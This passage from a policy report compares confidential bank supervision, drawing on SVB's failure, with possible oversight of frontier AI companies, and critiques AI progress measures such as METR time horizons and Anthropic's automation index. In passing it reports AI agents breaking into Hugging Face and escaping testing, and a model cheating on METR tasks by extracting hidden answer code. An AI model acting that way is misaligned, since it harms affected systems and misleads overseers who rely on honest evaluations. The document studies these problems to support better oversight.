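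The government had also promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. Depositors who read about a bank's shortfall knew it would be filled, so 2009 is weak evidence about what happens when bad results are published without such a promise. Credibility also mattered. In 2010 European regulators published tests of 91 banks, and only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but the country needed an international rescue within months, largely because of its banks.

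Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) later found no sign that the Federal Reserve's stress tests had reduced other people's incentives to gather information about banks. They also found that shares in tested US banks moved more, and traded more, when the Federal Reserve released results.

A Richmond Fed article from May 2009 argued that publishing stress tests did not justify publishing ordinary examinations. A stress test in a crisis is meant to restore confidence, which it can do only if people see the results. A routine examination depends more on what the bank is willing to tell the examiner.

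Some economists would make disclosure depend on the state of the economy. The finance researcher Chaigneau argues in Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* that regulators should withhold individual banks' results in good times, when depositors know that most banks are sound, and publish them when a wider crisis threatens. But depositors might learn to treat publication itself as a sign of a crisis.

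In June 2020, the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results under its pandemic scenarios. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure is the main point of a stress test, and that leaving out banks' names would undermine confidence in the test.

### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as technology companies deposited the money they had raised. Most of these deposits were above the insurance limit. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

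SVB's supervisors had noticed many problems. The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own work that April, along with more than two dozen previously confidential documents. SVB had 31 open safety findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Twelve were urgent, and the oldest dated from June 2019, but the public had not been told about any of them before the failure.

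| Date | What supervisors found or did | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity | Nothing |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management | Nothing |
| August 2022 | Cut the overall grade from 2 to 3 and began planning a memorandum of understanding | Nothing |
| November 2022 | Issued the first formal finding on interest-rate risk | Losses on bonds in the bank's filings |
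| February 2023 | Told the Federal Reserve Board that SVB had significant safety risks | Nothing |
| 10 March 2023 | Still had the memorandum in draft | The bank's failure |

Sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and the failure. The review gives several reasons for the delay.

When SVB passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, a new team took over its supervision. The old team had just given the bank good grades, and the new team hesitated to overturn them. By late 2021 the new team was considering a "deficient" grade for governance, but colleagues decided it didn't have enough evidence, and SVB received the grade about nine months later. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB, also sought agreement from staff in Washington before changing grades. The memorandum needed approval from several groups in Washington and from California's regulator.

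Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 staff warned SVB of a coming agreement on its computer systems, then dropped the agreement because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The hours scheduled for supervising SVB also fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, while the bank grew rapidly.

Supervisors also misjudged some of what they knew. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and its managers responded partly by choosing less cautious assumptions. The failures broke a Federal Reserve rule, but supervisors accepted the bank's view that the shortfall was an operational matter. In 2020 and 2021 they had also noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk, but raised them only informally.

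The Federal Reserve partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach to supervision after 2018. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead said that examiners had acted like management consultants and neglected the core financial risks. The list of findings partly supports this view, since 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rates. But the liquidity findings were serious and more than a year old, so better priorities alone would not have fixed the delay. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, 2023) also found that supervision had failed to adapt as the bank's risks changed.

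The review does not list secrecy among its reasons, but because the findings were secret, nobody outside could ask why they were still open. If the liquidity findings had been public in November 2021, shareholders might have pressed the bank to raise capital while investors were still keen on technology, or depositors might have fled earlier. The losses on SVB's bonds were smaller then, so an earlier run might have been less costly.

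Publication might also have made less difference than its supporters hope. CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that outsiders could have raised the alarm if they had known more about SVB's uninsured deposits and other positions. But by early 2023, SVB's own filings showed that most of its deposits were uninsured and that it had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep, nearly as much as its capital. Some investors noticed, but most depositors did not react until March. The failed internal tests and the supervisors' doubts about management, which were confidential, were more important than the details of SVB's deposits and other positions.

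In 2011, years before SVB failed, the inspector general reviewed 35 failures of smaller banks and found that examiners had often identified the main risks but acted too late, according to the Federal Reserve. Two other studies, begun after the 2008 crisis, criticised supervisors for being slow, deferential and too fond of consensus. Nobody formally finished either study, and both circulated mostly inside the Federal Reserve, where secrecy can protect supervisors as well as banks from scrutiny.

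### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since SVB's failure, US regulators have released more about how they test banks but have kept individual grades secret. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve revised its separate rating for large bank groups, part of what Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) describes as a shift in focus from process to material financial risk. A group can now count as well managed with one "deficient" grade out of three, the same number SVB's parent company had in August 2022.

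Federal regulators had the same aim in May 2026, when they proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. The grades would remain confidential. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that critics may object to giving management weaknesses less weight. SVB's history supports both sides. Its management grade was the only one to reach 3, but closer attention to interest rates might have exposed the real danger sooner.

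The FDIC and the OCC also proposed in 2026 to let banks share confidential findings more easily with business partners. According to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*, the OCC's version would let a bank show the findings to affiliates, certain service providers, incoming senior executives and up to three potential merger partners without asking first. Most recipients would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. A buyer could therefore learn about a bank's problems before a merger, but the bank's depositors and ordinary shareholders still could not see the findings.

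Regulators have had trouble protecting the confidential information they collect. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that an intruder had reached staff e-mails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. In July 2026 three agencies agreed on ways for examiners to view the most sensitive material, such as network diagrams, without always taking copies. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* suggests that the breach may have prompted the agreement, though the agencies did not say so.

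The Federal Reserve is making its stress tests more open. On 30 September 2026 its Board voted 6–1 to invite public comment each year on the test scenarios and on significant changes to its models (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years, which it expects to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements.

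The Federal Reserve (2026) presented the changes as improving transparency and public accountability. But Goldstein and Sapra advised against disclosing such models, because banks can prepare for a test whose workings they know. Michael Barr, who had led the SVB review, voted against the rules. He warned that the test would lose credibility and no longer effectively measure whether the largest banks had enough capital, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

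### What secrecy achieved and what it hid

SVB's supervisors knew about the bank's failed internal tests, weak board and falling income, so a lack of information was not their main problem. Secrecy may have helped them get this information, but they could also legally demand records and had staff who could check them. No study cited here separates these effects. Secrecy also avoided the risk that a published downgrade would start a run, but it hid the bank's condition and the supervisors' slowness from people who might have acted.

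Bank failures give a one-sided picture of supervision, because the public doesn't hear about banks that fix their faults after a private warning. Confidential supervision may work well at hundreds of banks for each one it fails to save, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking. The comparison with AI companies will use four features of bank supervision: standard returns, examiners with access to internal records, private findings that a bank must act on, and the power to enforce them.

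## What would confidential supervision of AI companies require?

No government yet supervises frontier AI companies the way it supervises banks. The EU's AI Office comes closest. It can demand information, test models and order changes, but it receives no regular figures and has no examiners inside the companies. The American and British bodies that test frontier models depend on the companies' cooperation.

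The table compares four bodies. CAISSI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the part of the US Commerce Department formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Part of bank supervision | EU AI Office | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | White House task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard returns | No, only requests for particular information | No | No | No |
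| Resident examiners | No, but it can test models | No, but it tests models by agreement | No, but it tests models by agreement | No |
| Private ratings | No | No | No | No |
| Power to order remedies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Penalties for false reports | Fines | General criminal law only | No dedicated penalty | General criminal law only |
| Secrecy law | A duty in the AI Act | General US law only | General UK law only | General US law only |

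### Standard returns

An AI company might file a quarterly return listing the number of tasks its agents carried out, the incidents it found at each level of severity, the share of staged sabotage attempts that its monitors caught, and how it divided its compute. The supervisor would first have to write rules for counting these, because AI companies have nothing like the accounting rules that banks already had.

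The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. By asking several companies the same questions, the AI Office can do something like a bank supervisor's horizontal examination. But each request must state its own legal basis, purpose and deadline, so it is closer to an examiner's letter than to a quarterly return.

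### Resident examiners

An examiner at an AI company would read incident logs, sit in when managers decide whether to start using a new model internally, and stage sabotage attempts to test the monitors. Testing a finished model from outside cannot replace this work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gave the example of an agent that books a flight, where the final booking may look correct but the full record of the agent's steps shows a serious mistake. Only the company has such records for its internal models.

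Few governments could staff such a programme today. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Suppose five companies each had ten resident examiners, and each examiner cost $400,000 a year including equipment and support (an invented figure). The total would be $20 million a year, twice CAISI's budget. AI companies also pay far more than governments, so the best examiners might not stay long.

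A panel of independent scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, advises the AI Office on the 2026 incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The panel can suggest questions, but it does not read a company's logs every week.

The AI Office's authority over internal models is also uncertain. CSET warned that the AI Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said the rules apply only once a model escapes from testing. If so, an examiner could not step in until after most near misses had happened. The Commission might get around this by treating an escape as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

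Frontier companies have promoted independent evaluators as another way to give outsiders access. But a company can limit what an evaluator sees or stop working with that evaluator, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### Private ratings

An AI rating might cover monitoring, control of agents, security of model weights, candour in reporting and management quality. Examiners would have to rely on judgement for nearly all of it. Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum, but nobody has set the share of misbehaviour that an AI company's monitors ought to catch, so one examiner might give a company that catches 75% a grade of 2 and another might give it a 4.

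The nearest thing to a private rating is a classified American test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, set up by Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that passes a certain threshold, before they first release it to selected partners. The test measures what a model can do but gives little information about how well the company controls it.

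The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on money from developers, check the assessments. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

Even the method of testing can be secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August. Bank regulators keep CAMELS grades secret but publish the criteria for each grade, so outsiders can argue about the criteria, as they did when regulators proposed new ones in May. An AI supervisor could also publish its criteria at little risk if it kept the test questions private.

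### Orders and penalties

A bank supervisor can start with a private finding and move up to a formal order. An AI supervisor might first ask a company to monitor all its internal agents instead of half of them, then set a deadline, and finally order it to stop using the agents until it complies.

The AI Office can already issue orders like these for models under its jurisdiction, including orders to restrict or withdraw a model. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

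No equivalent exists in the United States. California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under SB 53, lacks clear power to make companies change their behaviour, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The announcement founding the White House task force gave it no stated authority over companies, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. In September, six companies signed an accord with the president that promises internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

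The EU has also been slow to use its powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) called this an investigation. But on 4 December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings that month or in January, five to six months after the breach.

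Confidential supervision would require separate penalties for false reports. The AI Office can fine a company whose answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can bring up to five years in prison, and making a false entry meant to deceive bank examiners can bring up to 30 years.

Such laws do little about a company that doesn't look for incidents, because it can leave out those it never detected without lying. Bank regulators can fine a bank for an inaccurate report without proving that it meant to deceive them. An AI supervisor would need a similar power, along with a rule on how thoroughly companies must monitor their agents.

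### Secrecy and freedom of information

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone outside government.

For decades, courts generally applied the exemption to compulsory reports only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in 2019, in a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amounts individual shops received in food stamps. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy.

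A company's split of compute would almost certainly qualify for the exemption. Its incident count is less certain to qualify, since a requester could argue that a record of models disobeying instructions is not commercial information. Since 2016, agencies have generally also had to expect that release would harm an interest the exemption protects in order to withhold a record. They must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt part.

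Other laws add some protection. Agencies can withhold properly classified records, and an official who releases trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. A company can also sue to stop a planned release.

Congress could instead write a dedicated exemption for AI supervision. Exemption 8 covers bank examination reports, and California's SB 53 exempts incident reports. The new exemption would cover transcripts, interviews with staff and accounts of near misses, whether or not they were commercial. Company lawyers would know this in advance, so they would have less reason to remove details from a report.

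But a dedicated exemption could also cover records whose release would harm nobody, including evidence of the supervisor's delays. A company might send the supervisor embarrassing documents to try to make them secret. Congress could limit these problems by protecting only the supervisor's copy, excluding pooled figures from the exemption, and setting an end date for the protection. It could also require the agency to weigh the public interest before withholding anything. EU law requires this for commercial secrets, and British law usually does, but the American Exemption 4 does not.

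### How far does the comparison with banks hold?

Frontier AI resembles the top of the banking industry in some ways. Only a handful of companies would need a dedicated team of supervisors, as the largest banks do. Their records contain plans and weaknesses that competitors or attackers would like to see. Both industries can harm people who never chose to deal with them. The moderator of the German wiki was not an OpenAI customer, and taxpayers who pay for a bank's rescue may never have had an account at that bank.

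Bank supervisors keep their findings secret largely because they fear a run, and AI companies face no close equivalent. Customers who leave an AI company take their future business with them, but unlike depositors, they cannot withdraw money the company has already spent on computers. Bad news could still disrupt a company's fundraising, and attackers might rush to exploit a published weakness, though the company can usually fix a weakness before publication. An AI supervisor therefore has less reason than a bank supervisor to hide a poor overall grade. Its case for secrecy depends more on protecting technical details and encouraging companies to be candid.

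The supervisor's conflicts of interest are also a greater problem in AI. The White House task force's stated mission is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and one of its members is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose department may also buy the companies' products. A supervisor with that mission may hesitate to order a pause. The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

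Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has cited financial regulators that developed risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista. AI regulators could learn a lot from companies this way, but financial regulators also have examiners and enforcement powers, which Clayton's comparison leaves out.

### What a supervisor could do

A supervisor could use details that would be dangerous to publish. For example, if a company's monitors had missed a certain kind of sabotage, an examiner could read the records, ask the company to fix the gap, and test the fix before it was safe to publish the records.

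A supervisor could also act sooner. If it had heard in confidence about the first hacking incident in tests overseen by the contractor Irregular, it could have questioned Irregular's other clients that week, while the first company was still checking its facts.

An examiner with access to several companies' logs could also compare them to tell whether a low incident rate came from good control or from a narrow definition of "incident". Unlike a third party that only pools the companies' data, the examiner could order a recount.

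Confidential supervision would help only if the supervisor could require companies to make changes. A supervisor that could read the logs but only make suggestions would know much of what METR knows but have little more influence, except that companies might fear later government action.

Demanding more information from companies could also lead them to volunteer less. CSET noted that legal requirements may go out of date and are harder to change than informal requests. It suggested that governments also use invited testimony and voluntary partnerships. A supervisor could keep the required report short and let examiners ask for the rest.

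### Objections

Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Examiners may also come to see the world as the companies do, especially if they hope to work for one. Paying examiners more and limiting their moves to companies they have examined would help. A levy on AI companies could provide the money. A 0.1% levy on a company with $40 billion in revenue would raise $40 million, four times CAISSI's budget. But a supervisor funded by a few companies may not want to upset them, so the law should set the levy rather than let companies negotiate it.

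A government could also use confidential files for political ends, for example to threaten a company whose chief executive had criticised the president or to protect one that had supported him. CAISSI's position makes this worry more concrete. Its director was out within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there.

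Closer ties to the president could well bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people told the Associated Press, but they would not protect a company from unfair treatment. Published criteria, written reasons for each order and a right of appeal to a court would make favouritism harder to hide.

A central store of records on companies' weaknesses would also attract thieves, as the security incidents at the OCC and METR suggest. A supervisor can reduce this risk by collecting fewer records. Resident examiners can read detailed logs on the company's own computers and send only figures and findings to the supervisor's office. The supervisor would still have to protect its list of unresolved faults.

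Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a confidential supervisor was doing anything, as the long-open findings at SVB showed. The supervisor could publish some facts about its own work without naming companies. For instance, it might report that it had 12 open findings, five of them more than six months old. Readers could then ask why it had let those five stay open.

Finally, if American companies reported confidentially to Washington, other countries could be left uninformed when a company's agents affected their systems or citizens. Australia, for example, might have had to rely on Washington to tell it about the Medicare intrusion. Bank supervisors deal with a similar problem through "colleges", in which the supervisor in a large bank's home country shares information with supervisors elsewhere. An American AI supervisor could set up a college with the EU, Britain and Australia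 if its secrecy law allowed it. But a college would probably exclude China, and a home supervisor might still delay news that embarrassed its own industry. Affected countries would therefore also need a right to prompt notice directly from the company.

### Checks on the supervisor

Legislators can see material that the public cannot. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, though agencies may resist on other grounds. In August 2026, members of Congress asked why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. They could notice the change because earlier reports had been public. A legal duty to report to a committee every quarter would matter more for a supervisor that had never published anything. The report could name each company, list its unresolved findings and show how long each had been open, though committee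 members might be unable to discuss it in public.

An inspector general investigates an agency from within government and can check whether it did its job. After a costly bank failure, federal law requires the inspector general to review the bank's supervision. Congress could require a similar review after any serious incident at a supervised AI company. The Commerce Department has an inspector general, but the White House has none of its own, so moving CAISSI's senior officials there might put some of their work out of the inspector general's reach.

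Employees may know what neither examiners nor legislators do. CSET pointed out that most American whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, while much alarming behaviour at an AI company would be legal. SB 53 fills part of this gap in California. LawAI describes two levels of protection:

| Who | What they can report with protection |
|---|---|
| Any employee | A suspected breach of the law, such as an unreported critical incident or a false statement about catastrophic risk |
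| Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law |

The second group can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the company's response to a report, and tell the board about reports quarterly.

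The protections do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often use both for safety work. SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk applies here too, so an employee who expected 49 deaths might not be protected unless the company had also broken a law. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. The employee can also sue for damages, which may deter retaliation more than the fine.

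The AI Office has an anonymous channel too. According to Help Net Security, engineers, contractors and other insiders can report through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. A second channel lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain about its developer. A third, the public complaints tool, requires people to identify themselves and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. None of the three is designed for the owner of a website that an AI agent has broken into.

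A whistleblower channel makes concealment riskier even if few people use it, because managers cannot know who will. It also gives the supervisor another source to compare with the company's filing. But if an employee's report stays confidential, the employee has to trust the supervisor to act on it.

An AI supervisor could publish its findings and the companies' replies after a fixed delay, so that everyone could eventually check them. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve names banks that borrow from its emergency lending facility about two years after each loan, when the news is much less likely to start a run. After a similar delay, most of the AI models involved would be obsolete, and so would many of the trade secrets. The supervisor could leave out any weakness that still had no fix. But people affected by a supervisor's mistake in 2026 would not read about it until 2028, so they would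 still need prompt notice.

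## Why publish figures whose definitions are still changing?

A supervisor that published its findings after two years would let outsiders judge its work, but AI companies might by then be measuring quite different things. One argument for publishing much sooner is that today's measures are poor and outsiders can help to improve them. It has four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows which figures best show how far AI has taken over AI research, or how well companies control their models.
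2. Finding out takes many critics who can see the data and who disagree with each other.
3. A confidential reporting form fixes today's choice of figures and leaves the criticism to one government office.
4. Early publication therefore leads to better measures, even if the first figures are bad.

Few people dispute the first step. CSET called its workshop's list of indicators incomplete and offered it as a starting point. Chan and colleagues wrote that no single metric tracks AI R&D automation perfectly, and advised using several together so that each offsets the others' weaknesses. Sarma and colleagues support something like the second step. They want influential models of AI progress to face the same hostile testing as climate models, from institutions independent of the AI companies.

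CSET also comes closest to the third step when it warns that legal reporting requirements may go out of date. But CSET used this point to support informal sharing with government agencies, not publication, and the workshop's participants disagreed about what should be public. A law that made companies publish fixed figures could go out of date just as easily. A government office can also revise a confidential form, though it may be slow to do so. In 2026, US bank regulators proposed the first major revision of their CAMELS grades in 30 years.

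AI companies give other reasons for openness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that people need to understand where frontier AI is heading to have a meaningful say in it. Both are arguments for informing the public, and neither passage claims that publication would improve the measures.

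None of these works makes the whole argument, and no one has directly tested it on companies' internal figures. But several public measures of AI progress have turned out to be flawed, and it is often possible to tell who found the flaws.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which an AI model has a 50% chance of success. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

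chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's horizon is four hours and β is 1, it has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models this had moved the 50% point towards longer tasks, so the correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) explained the mistake in a post later that month without saying who had noticed it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for the figures, records the correction in a public log and links to the code and raw data. Anyone can therefore check the calculation, although METR announced this mistake itself.

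The March post also reports how much the results depended on other choices. The table gives the post's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the estimated length of tasks | 7 hours 38 minutes (very uncertain) |
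| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |

In the last row, a model that never failed a short task would have done better than Opus 4.6, yet its horizon would be three hours shorter. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. A reader who saw only the published horizon could mistake an improvement for a decline.

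The result for private tasks raised the suspicion that Anthropic had trained the model on the public tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not. METR thinks the gap more likely shows how much a few tasks can change the result. In January, METR (2026) had expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

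The choice of how to score cheating had a much larger effect in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited faults in the test or used methods the task prohibited, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first figure. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust.

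Suppose a government form had asked for the model's time horizon as a single number. A company following METR's usual rule would have entered 11.3 hours, and the official might never have learned how much that figure depended on the rule unless they knew to ask. On the other hand, a hurried journalist could have reported 270 hours as the model's true ability.

Outsiders have mostly criticised what the measure means. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. Others have fitted their own statistical models to METR's data, and one found that several growth curves matched recent results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A METR researcher replied that the other curves would probably fit older results badly, so the critic added those results and reached much the same conclusion as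 before. An exchange like this needs public data, and a single government office would have struggled to reproduce it.

But public criticism has not stopped people from misreading the figures. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. For example, a 12-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for 12 hours.

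A good measure can also stop working. METR ran controlled trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, but reported in early 2026 that the method had become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the raw results probably understated the gain. A law that required this figure every year would have kept it in use after it became unreliable.

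### Errors in two benchmarks

A test can have faulty questions as well as faulty statistics. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the set, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark as flawed that September.

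Epoch AI also had to correct its own test, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released a version that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private to stop companies from training models on them, which also means that few outsiders could have found the errors.

In both cases, an organisation that had made or helped make the test reported the fault. METR's correction followed the same pattern. This counts against the idea that better measures depend mainly on a crowd of outside critics. Publicity may still have helped, since an organisation has more reason to check a figure that thousands of people use, but it is unclear from these cases how much.

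Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute that publishes an annual review of AI, found that models reach top scores within months on tests designed to last for years. If legislators wrote one of these tests into law, they could soon be collecting scores that no longer distinguished between companies.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, a measure drawn from internal records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined workplace Slack messages and other documents and graded the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI does the task without any human involvement.

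Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Anthropic used its own models to assign the grades.

Part of the rise to 26% could come from the cut-off between levels. Suppose that in February a researcher gave Claude two instructions for each of 25 tasks out of 100, and in August gave it only one. If the graders placed the line between levels 3 and 4 at a single instruction, the share that Claude led would rise from zero to 25%, though the researcher had sent only 25 fewer short messages. If a newer model graded August's work and was more generous than the one that graded February's, some of the change would also come from the grading. Anthropic could test for this by having one model grade both months again.

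The index also does not measure how much AI speeds up research. CSET described Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the overall gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the rest. If the 26% were a share of working time, and AI did that work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go at most 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller, because a person still has to supervise.

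Code output has a similar weakness. METR (2026) suggested that Anthropic's researchers could be producing much more code without a matching gain in research, since AI may write longer code than a person would, and some of it may be of little value. Suppose a hypothetical team goes from 100 lines a day to 800. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the 800 lines do the work of 400. If half of that work is worth only a tenth as much, the total falls to the equivalent of 220 lines, so the team writes eight times as much code but gains only 2.2 times as much value. METR urged companies to develop better measures of code output than line counts.

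In May METR (2026), an outside reviewer, assessed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the broad questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, but still criticised the survey. Anthropic seems to have been willing to revise its report.

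The writer Ramez Naam has questioned the broader claim of rapid acceleration. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

News reports described the index less precisely than Anthropic had defined it. Yeni Şafak reported in *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* that Claude was directing more than a quarter of the company's research, although at level 4 a person gives the instruction and supervises. Anthropic had also disclosed that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety, or 12% counting only research driven by AI. Mint described this as safety work in general, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described it as safety monitoring, which is much narrower.

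A rule based on such an index would make its definitions matter even more. Sarma and colleagues suggested that governments reconsider their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic had passed that threshold by August 2026 if "substantially" means level 3 or above, but was about halfway to it if the word means level 4.

### The case for waiting

Someone who accepts these criticisms could conclude that companies should keep their figures private until the definitions settle. Early figures can mislead people, and a later correction may not reach everyone who saw the original. Misalignment incident counts are an especially clear example, because a company finds more cases as its monitors improve.

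Suppose a company's AI systems cause 200 incidents every quarter. At first its monitors detect 20% of them, so it reports 40. It then buys better monitors that detect 60%, and reports 120. The published count triples, although the systems behave as before. The table compares this with other changes the company might have gone through.

| What changed | Incidents that occurred | Share detected | Incidents reported |
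|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting point) | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Better monitors | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Better monitors and safer AI systems | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| More dangerous AI systems | 400 | 20% | 80 |

A reader who saw only the last column would think the company in the fourth row was safer than the one in the second, though the company in the fourth row had twice as many incidents. The company in the third row halved its incidents but still reported more than it did at the start.

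Companies can also choose which figures to release. If a company tracks ten figures that move independently, each as likely to improve as to get worse, at least one will improve 99.9% of the time, so the company will almost always have good news to announce. While definitions are still changing, it could also calculate each figure in several ways and publish the most flattering version. A fixed form removes this freedom. On this view, much of the form's value comes from its rigidity, which counts as a fault in the argument for early publication.

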